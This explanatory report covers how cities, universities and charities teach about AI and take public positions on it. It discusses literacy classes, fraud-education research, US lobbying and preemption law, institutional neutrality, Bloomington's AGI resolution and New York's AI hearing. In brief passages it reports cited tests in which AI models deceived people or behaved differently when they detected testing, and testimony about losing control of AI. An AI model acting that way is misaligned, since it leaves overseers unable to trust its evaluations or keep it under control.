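Students at San José State objected to the library's AI centre for another reason, its links to companies with military contracts. More than a dozen protested in April 2026, and some hung a banner reading "AI Center for War and Genocide" over the centre's sign. This account comes from *San Jose students disrupt so-called “AI Center for Civic and Social Good”*, an article in Fight Back! News, an activist outlet sympathetic to the protesters. A library that accepts a company's help can end up having to defend the company's other business.

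Supplier-funded teaching is now common in California. In 2025 Google offered AI training and tools to more than 2 million students and faculty at the state's community colleges, according to the California Community Colleges (2025). News From The States reports that some faculty worry about losing control over how students use AI in their classes. The GovAI Coalition may also face a conflict of interest. Its questionnaires help governments scrutinise suppliers, but as a nonprofit it plans to raise money from paid training and private sponsors, according to Macasero in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

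Sponsorship can influence which subjects a class covers, even if nobody says anything false. The AI x Library Project, which the commentator Van Jones runs with Google as a partner, offers library workshops on subjects such as marketing with AI. In Black Enterprise's *Dream Machine’s AI x Library Project Is Changing the Game*, Jones says that Black Americans are often "threat-sensitive" about technology and that his project concentrates on opportunity. Local librarians help choose the topics, so they can ask for one on risks.

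A university can write its own course. San Francisco State University's *AI Literacy Education Program* (2026) includes a 60-minute introduction to generative AI that covers its accuracy and ethics as well as writing prompts, and a separate class on analysing the technology critically.

### Recognising fraud and false content

The City of Boston's *AI Literacy Workshops* (2026) include one on scams and another on checking whether something online is true. The city sends a trained facilitator with handouts for free. The host, which could be a charity, a church or a residents' association, provides a room, a date and at least 20 people. Boston offers the sessions in several languages and adapts them to groups such as older people and immigrants. The city hasn't published results, so evidence on whether the workshops are effective has to come from studies of similar teaching.

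*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with about 81,000 participants. Teaching reduced belief in false claims by 0.27 standard deviations and improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.76. This means the average person who had been taught rejected false claims better than about 61% of those who hadn't, and told true from false better than about 78%.

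*A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest experiments, which tested a short list of tips from Facebook, such as checking the source and being sceptical of headlines. In a representative US sample, 32% of people who hadn't seen the tips rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 24% of those who had. In a workshop of 20 people, that would mean one or two fewer people believing a given false headline. The effect was smaller but still measurable several weeks later. The tips made no difference in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media.

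A longer course for older Americans did better. Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention for Older Adults Improves Resilience to Fake News*, found that participants judged 64% of headlines correctly before the course and 85% after it, while a comparison group went from 55% to 57%. But the participants had chosen to take the course and started out ahead of the comparison group, so they may have been unusually keen to learn.

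Teaching people to doubt what they see can make them doubt too much. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,100 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information, but also in true information. A class on AI-made content could likewise lead a resident to ignore a genuine flood warning.

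The benefit also fades. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) studied an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by using them. Players kept the benefit for at least three months if the researchers tested them regularly, but lost much of it within two months without the tests.

These studies all measured judgements about headlines and posts, which is different from losing money to a scam. The most realistic fraud experiment is *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), by Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues. The researchers warned past fraud victims about a particular scam, and two or four weeks later a former telemarketer rang them with a mock scam. People who had heard a warning were less likely to accept the offer, even if the warning concerned a different scam. A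 warning about the same scam led to more outright refusals, but its effect weakened between the second and fourth weeks, while the effect of a warning about a different scam did not.

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2022), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues found that a short online lesson made people less willing to put money into fraudulent investments when tested later. The benefit could last six months if people received a reminder.

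Most of this research predates convincing AI fakes, and lists of visual clues, such as malformed hands, go out of date as the fakes improve. A class should therefore concentrate on habits that work even when the fake is perfect. For example, if a caller who sounds like her grandson asks for bail money, a grandmother can hang up and call him on the number she already has, without having to judge whether the voice was real.

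### Taking part in decisions

The National Domestic Workers Alliance, the nonprofit behind the Ask Aya chatbot, taught some of its members about AI by letting them question the people who build it. In 2024 about a dozen elected members of its worker councils travelled to Silicon Valley with the alliance's leaders. Wong and colleagues report that they met representatives of Anthropic and Google, ethicists, scholars and lawmakers, and heard that AI could worsen the already unequal relationship between workers and employers. Anthropic says the group then took its findings to a national assembly.

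The alliance also asked 1,000 workers what problem it should solve and whether it should use AI at all, which led to the launch of Ask Aya in 2025. Domestic workers sit on the committees that plan and design Ask Aya, and the alliance's strategy chief, Alistair Stephenson, says the alliance would stop building AI products if the workers collectively decided against them. The members had a practical reason to learn because they had a decision to make, whereas residents who take ChatGPT Fundamentals have no say in what their city does with AI.

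The relationship wasn't entirely independent, because Anthropic, which the workers questioned, now features the alliance on its website as a customer and so has also benefited from the visit.

The National Domestic Workers Alliance reports that 93% of workers in a beta test of its chatbot used the advice in real conversations at work, and that one in four negotiated better pay or benefits. These figures are encouraging but weak evidence that the chatbot helps, because people who volunteer to test such a tool are probably more willing than most to ask for a raise, and some would have done so anyway. The alliance aims to bring 220,000 workers onto the platform by 2027, and the Clinton Foundation's *Unlock Opportunities for Domestic Workers with AI* values the two-year commitment at $6.05 million. That is about $27.50 per worker if the alliance meets its target, but few charities could raise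 the total.

Manchester, England, and a public library in Aiea, Hawaii, have chosen cheaper methods. Manchester's People's Panel for AI began with roadshows, where university researchers explained the basics to residents and then discussed questions such as whether people could trust AI in social care, according to The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025). The Aiea library planned a discussion for 12 people in October 2026 on whether AI is inevitable, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Why AI is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2026). With help from a nonprofit, the AI Safety & Awareness Project, it would show a video by Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, before the group discussion. This format costs almost nothing, but a library that shows only Harris gives residents a single viewpoint, as does one that shows only OpenAI's videos.

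No study seems to have followed people after an AI class to see whether they went to a council meeting or challenged a decision. The closest evidence comes from America in One Room, a 2019 event where more than 500 randomly chosen US voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other national issues. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found that participants voted differently from a control group a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement. A 90-minute library class would probably have a much smaller effect.

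### What a small organisation can run itself

In San Diego, a City Heights nonprofit opened its own AI lab to teach residents new software, as Ludy (2026) reported in November in *City Heights nonprofit opens San Diego County's first AI lab*. The city's public library is instead offering Google's career courses, according to KPBS's *SD library system to offer Google certificate program* (2026). Most small organisations should use existing material for general topics and spend their own time teaching what only they know.

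| Purpose | What to borrow | What to prepare locally |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | A company's or university's course | How to switch the tool off, what the free version does with personal data, and which tasks to keep away from it |
| Recognising fraud | A city facilitator and handouts, where they exist | Scams that clients have actually met, and the charity's real phone number |
| Taking part in decisions | A speaker or video on each side of the question | Which AI systems affect these people, and how to complain or appeal |

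Fraud is probably the best first topic for the invented eviction charity, because a tenant who sends a deposit to a fake landlord may have nothing left for a real one. The charity could hold a one-hour class for 20 clients and text them a reminder every two months. If a caseworker spends four hours preparing, an hour teaching and half an hour on each of five reminders, the class and reminders take seven and a half hours of staff time in the first year.

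The charity can test the class by asking clients beforehand to sort ten messages, five genuine and five fake. They sort new sets right after the class and again three months later. Mistakes on the genuine messages should count too, because a tenant who takes a real notice of her court date for a fake may delete it.

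## May a city, a university or a charity take a public position on AI?

Cities, universities and charities may all take public positions on AI, within different limits. US tax law bars charities from backing candidates and caps their lobbying. A city council can state almost any opinion, but a higher level of government can remove its power to make rules about AI. The limits on universities are mostly self-imposed. Under a policy of institutional neutrality, a university takes no official position on public controversies that don't concern its own functioning.

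### Charities and candidates

Most US charities are exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Charities with this exemption may not support or oppose candidates for public office, a ban the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calls absolute in *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. The ban also covers educational institutions, according to an IRS notice on the Federal Election Commission's website.

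A charity could now break this rule by accident when it speaks about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The hypothetical eviction charity may say that tenant-screening software makes mistakes, but it may not tell tenants to vote against the councillor who defends the software.

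Other cases are less clear, because the IRS weighs all the circumstances. National Law Review's *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026), a guide for churches on rules that also apply to other charities, warns that speaking on an issue closely tied to one candidate can count as prohibited campaigning. Even a link to a candidate's website may count. Charities may hold candidate debates, but they must invite everyone on equal terms and cover a broad range of topics, so a debate on AI alone would be risky.

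Several churches tried to overturn the ban in court, with the Trump administration's support. A federal judge dismissed the case on 31 March 2026, and the appeals court had not ruled by September. The settlement proposed in the case covered only what those churches told their own congregations, so it would not have helped a secular charity. Enforcement has long been lax. KETR's *Texas judge rejects push to let churches make political endorsements* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 20 churches violating the ban over two years, more than the IRS had investigated in the previous decade. A charity would still be unwise to rely on lax enforcement, because the IRS can tax the spending or revoke the charity's tax exemption, in which case donors lose their tax deduction.

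### The lobbying allowance

Charities may lobby, which means trying to influence legislation, as long as it remains a limited part of their work. By default, the IRS considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, counting volunteers' time as well as money. The law sets no percentage, but most tax practitioners consider 3–5% of activities safe, according to *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021), a guide from Alliance for Justice, an association that advises nonprofits on advocacy.

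Most charities can choose a clearer test, in section 501(h) of the tax code, by filing a one-page form at any time in the tax year. The test counts only money, and IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the sliding scale. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes, the sum is:

| Part of annual spending | Share allowed | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
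| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2,000,000 | 12.5% overall | $250,000 |

The charity may spend its whole $250,000 allowance on lobbying legislators directly, but at most a quarter of it, $62,500, on appeals that urge the public to contact legislators, often called grassroots lobbying. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same one-quarter limit in its lobbying guide, so the limit is current.

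If the charity spent $290,000 on direct lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25% tax on the $40,000 over its limit, or $10,000. According to the IRS, it would lose its exemption only if its average spending over four years exceeded 150% of either limit, which for this charity means more than $375,000 a year in total or more than $93,750 a year on appeals to the public.

Few small charities would come close to these limits, because they would run out of staff time long before they used up the legal allowance. If the eviction charity's manager spent ten working days on a bill about tenant screening, at an assumed cost of $350 a day, she would use $3,500, or 1.4% of the allowance. Ten volunteers who spent an afternoon at the council would use none of it.

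The spending test suits large organisations less well because the allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A private university that spends $1 billion a year would be limited to 0.1% of its budget, so it would probably do better under the vague default rule. Churches and private foundations can't choose the spending test. Federal law also imposes a heavy tax on lobbying by private foundations, so a funder such as the James Irvine Foundation can host discussions about AI and pay for research, but can't campaign for a bill as its grantees can.

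A charity that wants to lobby more can set up a separate "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions, and the charity must keep the two organisations' accounts separate.

### What doesn't count as lobbying

The tax rules define lobbying by its connection to legislation, which includes a city council's ordinances, resolutions and budget as well as bills in Congress. Under the spending test, direct lobbying means telling legislators or their staff which side to take on specific legislation. An appeal to the public counts only if it also asks people to act. For the eviction charity, the rules work out like this:

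| What the charity does | Is it lobbying? |
|---|---|
| Publishes a study of errors in tenant-screening software | No, if it presents the facts fairly and doesn't urge readers to contact legislators |
| Comments on a housing agency's draft regulation | No |
| Asks the city's benefits office to switch off a faulty chatbot | No |
| Gives evidence at a council committee's written request | No |
| Asks a councillor to support an ordinance on the software | Yes, direct |
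| Emails supporters and asks them to ring their councillors | Yes, an appeal to the public |
| Urges people to vote for a ballot measure on data centres | Yes, direct, because the voters are acting as the legislature |

The study can reach a conclusion, even one that favours a particular bill. But if the charity later sends it out and asks readers to ring legislators, the cost of the research may count towards the limit on public appeals.

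Comments on regulations are probably the most useful of these options, because agencies decide many of the details that affect a charity's clients, such as how a person can appeal an automated decision. A charity with good records of chatbot errors has evidence that the agency may lack. Charities that receive federal grants generally can't use that money to lobby, even if they are well below their lobbying limit.

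### The English rules

Charity law in England and Wales sets no percentage limit on what a charity may spend campaigning to change the law. The Charity Commission, the regulator, allows such a campaign if it supports the charity's purposes. An English eviction charity could spend a third of its budget for a year on changing the law on tenant screening, if its trustees could justify this as a good way to prevent homelessness. The American charity would pay a tax on any lobbying spending above 12.5% of its budget.

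The English rules are stricter in other ways. An organisation set up for a political purpose, such as winning a law against training larger AI models, can't be a charity. A charity can't make campaigning its only continuing activity, and it must never support a party or candidate. It must also register with the Electoral Commission if, before a general election, it spends more than £10,000 on activity that could reasonably be seen as an attempt to influence voters.

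So the American charity needs a ledger, while the English one needs trustees who can explain how a campaign helps its clients.

### A city council and its agencies

An elected council can act on AI by resolution or by ordinance. A resolution states an opinion or makes a request, such as asking Congress to regulate AI developers, and normally binds nobody. An ordinance is local law, such as New York City's requirements for software used in hiring. Councillors answer to voters for both, so a council can take a side on a disputed question without an expert's permission.

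An agency such as the benefits office has no mandate of its own. Its director answers to the mayor or city manager, and if she announced that the office favoured a pause in AI development, she would be claiming authority she had not been given. She can still publish how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, testify when the council asks, and tell the city's legislative staff what a bill would cost. These powers matter because most of the evidence councillors need on the city's own AI comes from agencies.

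Agency staff can speak as private citizens, within limits. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A caseworker who writes to a newspaper about AI in general therefore has stronger First Amendment protection than one who criticises her agency's chatbot in a memo she was paid to write. Cities aren't bound by the charity rules on lobbying and can hire lobbyists, but courts in California and several other states don't allow them to spend public funds on campaigning for one side of a ballot measure.

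Small governments often take public positions through associations. The National Association of Counties opposed any federal ban on state and local AI rules. In the association's request to its members, *Oppose the State and Local Moratorium on AI Policymaking*, Dowdall asks them to press Congress and argues that a ban without a federal standard to replace local rules would only expose residents to harm. A county with no lobbyist of its own can use these arguments, though it has to accept wording that suits thousands of other counties.

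### Preemption

Under preemption, the law of a higher level of government overrides that of a lower one. A state can override its cities, and Congress can override both. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, already preempts new local ordinances on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San José couldn't pass one even if Congress did nothing.

Federal law can displace state and local law in three ways. Congress can say so in a statute, the two laws can conflict, or federal rules can be so complete that they leave no room for others. The president can't do it alone, since an executive order needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute. Butler (2025) makes this point about the administration's plans in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. He leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption, but the principle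 isn't partisan.

By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had broadly overridden state or local AI laws. Congress came closest in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In May 2026, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* listed several steps that had stalled, including the Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws.

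On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. A lawsuit may therefore influence legislators without reaching judgment, although the timing alone doesn't prove that it did here.

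The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes cities and almost certainly every university. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would stop any state or "political subdivision", which includes cities, from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

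The White House had asked for more in March. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the White House framework would bar states from regulating AI development and from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that is legal without it. The table shows how the two proposals, neither of which is law, would probably affect a city.

| What the city does | White House framework | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
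|---|---|---|
| Passes a resolution asking for stronger AI laws | No effect | No effect |
| Sets rules for buying and using its own AI | Mostly safe, though the framework mentions only states' purchasing | Safe |
| Decides where a data centre may go | Safe | Not affected |
| Requires employers to audit hiring software | At risk, because hiring without AI is lawful | Safe, as a rule for users |
| Requires developers to publish safety tests | Barred | Barred for catastrophic risk |

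The bill may soon become more favourable to cities. Democrats won the House in November by at least 259 seats to 173, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, may proceed without her Republican partner. On 19 November she released an outline under which the bill would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, but the full text had not appeared ten days later. It is also unclear who would decide whether a law is stronger. An ordinance that required different disclosures, in a different format, might be neither stronger nor weaker.

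Industry's case for a single national rule is more convincing for the duties a city places on developers than for anything else a city does. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. His association also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The US has some 90,000 local governments, and a developer couldn't sensibly follow a separate testing rule for each.

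On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role in catastrophic risk but wanted states to keep responsibility for fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objected to a proposed three-year preemption period because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His division of work would suit most cities, which cannot test a frontier model but know which landlords and employers use scoring software.

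### The case for a silent university

The best-known argument for institutional neutrality is in the University of Chicago's two-page *Kalven Report* (1967). It came from a committee of seven professors, chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. The university's president had asked them that year, during the Vietnam War, what role the university should play in political and social action.

The committee started from the university's purpose, which is to discover, improve and pass on knowledge. That work includes criticising society, and the committee expected a good university to upset people. But the critics are individual professors and students, and the university is "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic." A university also cannot reach a collective view without overriding the members who disagree. If a computer science department votes 45 to 15 for a pause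 in AI development, its statement commits 15 people to a view they reject, and a junior lecturer among them may decide to keep quiet next time.

The committee set "a heavy presumption" against universities taking positions, with two exceptions. The first is that a university must defend itself when society threatens its mission or free inquiry. The second arises when a university acts as an institution by owning property, accepting money, awarding honours or joining other organisations. In exceptional cases, these dealings may conflict so seriously with basic social values that the university must weigh the consequences.

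One of the seven, the economist George Stigler, rejected part of this. He wrote that the university should run its business affairs honourably but never use them to promote moral or political values. His version is easier to apply, but under it a university would find it hard to turn down a legal donation from a company whose products it found repugnant.

Critics reply that a university is never neutral, because its investments and contracts favour one side whether or not its president says anything. The objection has some merit, and the second exception partly allows for it. Students have cited the report in arguments with the university ever since. Jamie Kalven, the chairman's son, wrote in Chicago's student newspaper that it had framed decades of such disputes, including one over companies that did business in Sudan.

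Another objection is that university leaders can turn to neutrality when speaking out gets them into trouble. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, many US university presidents made statements about Black Lives Matter and the 2021 attack on the Capitol, and the Kalven Report returned to prominence after statements on the Israel-Gaza war. Harvard adopted a similar policy in 2024. A university that goes silent only after its own statements have angered donors will struggle to persuade people that it is acting on principle.

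A third objection to neutrality is that universities employ many of the people who understand AI best, and the public might benefit from hearing what they think. But those people disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe as much as about remedies. An official university view on the risk of human extinction from AI would hide that disagreement, and a policymaker would learn more from hearing two of the university's professors argue. Neutrality is therefore easier to defend on this question than on one where nearly all researchers agree.

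### When the university builds AI or sells AI degrees

Many decisions about AI fall outside the neutrality rule. A university has to choose which chatbot to license, what students may use in exams and which data staff may share. These decisions concern its own functioning, so a president who cited neutrality to avoid making them would be misusing the idea.

A university with an AI laboratory can also speak about laws that would affect its research. If a bill required a government licence to download open models, the university could explain which projects would stop, because the bill would restrict inquiry. If it also argued that regulation would make the country lose its lead over China, it would be joining a general dispute that goes beyond its own functioning. It would also have a financial interest in the outcome, and should state how much AI companies pay it.

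A university acts as an institution when it accepts that money, so the Kalven committee's second exception applies. Faculty and students can question the decision through the university's normal channels. Protesters at San José State objected more loudly to an AI centre's links with military contractors. Neutrality doesn't entitle the administration to refuse to discuss the contract.

Selling AI degrees creates a subtler conflict. A university that promises in its brochure that AI will transform every profession takes a side on a disputed question. It may not think of this as a public position, but applicants will pay tuition relying on it. If the university then declines to comment on AI and job losses, it looks like it is protecting a product. It could limit its advertising to what it knows, such as what the course covers and what past graduates earn, and let instructors teach the evidence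 against the optimistic forecasts.

### Academics as individuals

None of this restricts what a professor may say. The Kalven committee paired institutional silence with individual freedom, and the widely adopted 1940 statement of the American Association of University Professors says that academics who speak as citizens should be free from institutional discipline but should make clear that they aren't speaking for the university. The First Amendment covers professors at public universities, though the Supreme Court in *Garcetti* left open how far its ruling on speech made as part of official duties applies to teaching and scholarship. At a private university, legal protection depends largely on contracts and policies.

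A professor can sign an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, or endorse a candidate who promises one, as long as she acts in her own name and without the university's resources. Writing to a legislator on her own time doesn't count as lobbying by the university, but arguing for a bill does when the university sends her to do it.

University presidents have less room than professors to give personal opinions on AI. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that supports institutional neutrality, treats leaders who speak on their own behalf as a grey area. The public will usually take a president's opinion on AI regulation as the university's, even if she adds a disclaimer. A professor runs less of that risk, but if an AI company funds her research, she should tell a legislative committee so before she testifies.

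## Do the positions they take change anything?

The effect of a public position depends largely on who has to obey it. American cities have recently tried resolutions that oblige nobody to act, rules for their own agencies, and legal duties on private companies.

| Measure | Vote | Who has to obey it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomington's resolution on the existential risk of AI | 9–0, June 2026 | Only the city clerk, who had to send out copies | No known reply |
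| New York City's GUARD Act | Unanimous, November 2025 | City agencies | Unclear whether its oversight office is operating |
| New York City's ten AI bills | No known vote | AI companies, city contractors and agencies | Still before the council |
| New York City's ban on surveillance pricing | 44–5, November 2026 | Businesses that sell to consumers | Becomes law unless the mayor, who supports it, vetoes it |
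| Seattle's pause on large data centres | 9–0, June 2026 | Developers | Lasts a year |

### Bloomington's resolution

On 10 June 2026, the council of Bloomington, a university city in Indiana, voted unanimously to ask for a halt to the most ambitious AI development, and the mayor later signed the text. Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 18 reasons, most of which concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match and then surpass human abilities in every domain. The council cites warnings from researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, and tests in which AI models deceived people or behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested.

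The council urges elected officials at every level to learn about AI and its dangers, and invites other local governments to help develop shared safeguards. It asks federal representatives to find out how serious the threat is, impose a moratorium on AGI development unless its safety is "guaranteed", and seek international agreements. It tells the city clerk to send copies to the state legislature, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and the president.

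Nobody can guarantee that a future technology carries no risk of extinction, so the moratorium, taken literally, would never end. The resolution also places no requirements on Bloomington's own departments. According to the Bloomington Common Council's online record, the resolution doesn't amend the city code, so a department could still have launched an untested chatbot.

None of the recipients seems to have replied publicly, and it's unclear whether any other council has accepted the invitation. The vote drew modest interest. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* reports that a few residents spoke, and that the sponsor, Dave Rollo, had contacted Indiana University researchers who work on safe and beneficial AI.

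The last of the 18 reasons overstates Anthropic's position by saying that the company "called for a global pause" on developing the most powerful AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, published six days before the vote, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, a condition nobody could meet in June 2026, and argued that one company stopping alone would accomplish much less.

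The mistake probably came from a headline. The council cites a story by the news agency AFP, which The New Indian Express appears to have run as *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. In the headline Anthropic calls for a pause, in the first sentence it suggests one, and the conditions come further down. *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI development* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) more precisely described a call for coordination that would allow a potential pause.

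The resolution has smaller errors too. It describes a March 2023 article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as a response to an open letter from September 2025. It also describes a 300,000-fold rise in the computing used to train AI between 2012 and 2019, with a doubling every 3.43 months. At that rate the rise would take a little over five years, not seven.

None of this disproves the council's concern, and its claim about Anthropic looked stronger by the autumn. In September, after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to KSAT, a Texas television station. But a resolution can only persuade, and a congressional aide who finds one wrong footnote has an easy reason to ignore the rest. Somebody could have read the original source behind each of the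 18 reasons in a day or two.

### What earlier resolutions achieved

The closest precedent is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Hundreds of city councils, county councils and New England town meetings endorsed it. In November 1982, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot.

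Congress noticed the calls for a nuclear freeze. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes, and in May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149. Later that month the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn, and the United States never adopted it.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argues that the peace movement helped push the Reagan administration into arms talks. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) is more sceptical, and describes how mainstream politicians took up the movement's language while diluting its demands. The two accounts are compatible, but neither can separate the effect of the council votes from the effects of the ballot measures,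 the mass marches and the pressure from European allies, which all happened at about the same time.

The freeze is therefore weak evidence that a single resolution matters, but better evidence that hundreds might when voters back them at the ballot box. A member of Congress could read the 1982 results as a forecast of the next election, but she could learn very little about her district from one vote in Bloomington. The freeze campaigners' request was also simpler, because both superpowers would stop together. Bloomington asks for a national moratorium and, in a separate section, for international agreements, without making one depend on the other.

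A resolution might still change the city that passes it, but the best evidence from climate policy is discouraging. In *Do City Climate Plans Reduce Emissions?* (2012), Adam Millard-Ball compared Californian cities with and without climate plans. Those with plans had more green buildings and spent more on walking and cycling, but he found little evidence that the plans were the cause. Residents' environmental views seemed to explain both the plans and the spending. Likewise, a city that buys AI more carefully after passing an AI resolution might have done so anyway.

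Councils can also soften a text before voting on it. In January 2026, a committee in Berkeley, California, considered ten AI principles for the city and asked for parts of the proposal to be "less prescriptive". The version sent to the full council in March, *The Berkeley Rule* (Bartlett and Tregub, 2026), only "encourages" staff to consider the principles when they plan and oversee AI systems, so staff could comply without following them.

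Cities went further in the campaign against apartheid, when dozens of them sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that the boycott had hardly any visible effect on the value of those companies. The cities may have contributed politically to the sanctions Congress imposed in 1986 over President Reagan's veto, but the study doesn't test this.

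### New York's hearing

New York City's council wants to put duties on the AI companies themselves. Its speaker, Julie Menin, announced a package of bills on 25 September 2026. She had also sponsored one of the GUARD Act bills, according to the New York City Council. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that all 51 members met as one committee on 5 October to discuss the new package, for the first time since 2022. The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the world, according to *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (CBS News, 2026). That may be true of city councils, but national legislatures had questioned AI companies before.

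The package has ten bills. The table covers the main ones, as described in Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) and Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*.

| What the bill would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Ban AI systems from the city unless an outside body has validated them and a person can shut them down, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation | Congress may forbid cities to require outside audits of developers |
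| Let people sue a company whose weak safeguards allowed foreseeable misuse | The victim has to prove that the misuse was foreseeable |
| Protect employees and some contractors who report AI dangers to the public | Many employees of the leading developers work in California |
| Give people whose complaints lead to fines a 25% share | The city has to investigate the complaint first |
| Make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours | A contractor that resells a model may not know about the developer's incidents |
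| Make city agencies report how AI affects their workforce | Agencies would report on themselves |

Other bills would ban unauthorised AI impersonations of public officials and set privacy rules for conversations with chatbots, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026).

The lead bill is the most ambitious and probably the hardest to enforce. It would have an outside body check a system's performance, privacy, safety and effects on different groups. New York's existing audit rule for hiring software has proved hard to enforce. A shutdown control helps only if someone is willing to use it, and the city was slow to switch off its own MyCity chatbot.

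The rule for contractors looks sturdier, because the city would be setting terms for its own purchases. Its 24-hour limit is far shorter than the 83 days that passed before OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach. When a contractor resells another company's model, the city would need to require the contractor to get the same promise from the developer.

### The companies' answers

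Menin had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Four companies sent other staff, who answered under oath. SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Menin said the council would take legal action, Infobae reports.

Three former employees of AI companies also testified. Coxon told the council he thought that, on the current path, humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, which could end in human extinction. He asked for a halt to progress on frontier models until developers could verify that it was safe to continue.

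Menin asked each company to put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. She said companies shouldn't train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the reply "flippant at best". Shane Cahill of Meta gave no figure either, saying he didn't have the company's risk framework to hand.

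Dwyer's answer deserved a better response. Any percentage would have been a guess, but she had named a standard. The council could have asked her what evidence would show that a model met it, and whether OpenAI's newest model did. She said less about liability. When Menin asked whether the companies would accept legal responsibility if their models caused deaths, injuries or serious financial losses, Dwyer said that OpenAI took its responsibility for safety very seriously.

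According to EPIC (2026), the privacy group, which testified at the hearing and favours stricter rules, none of the four representatives could confirm that their company had liability insurance for a catastrophe. Without insurance, victims would depend on what the company could pay. The representatives' answers were probably the most useful information from the hearing, since any legislator can now ask the same question and compare the responses.

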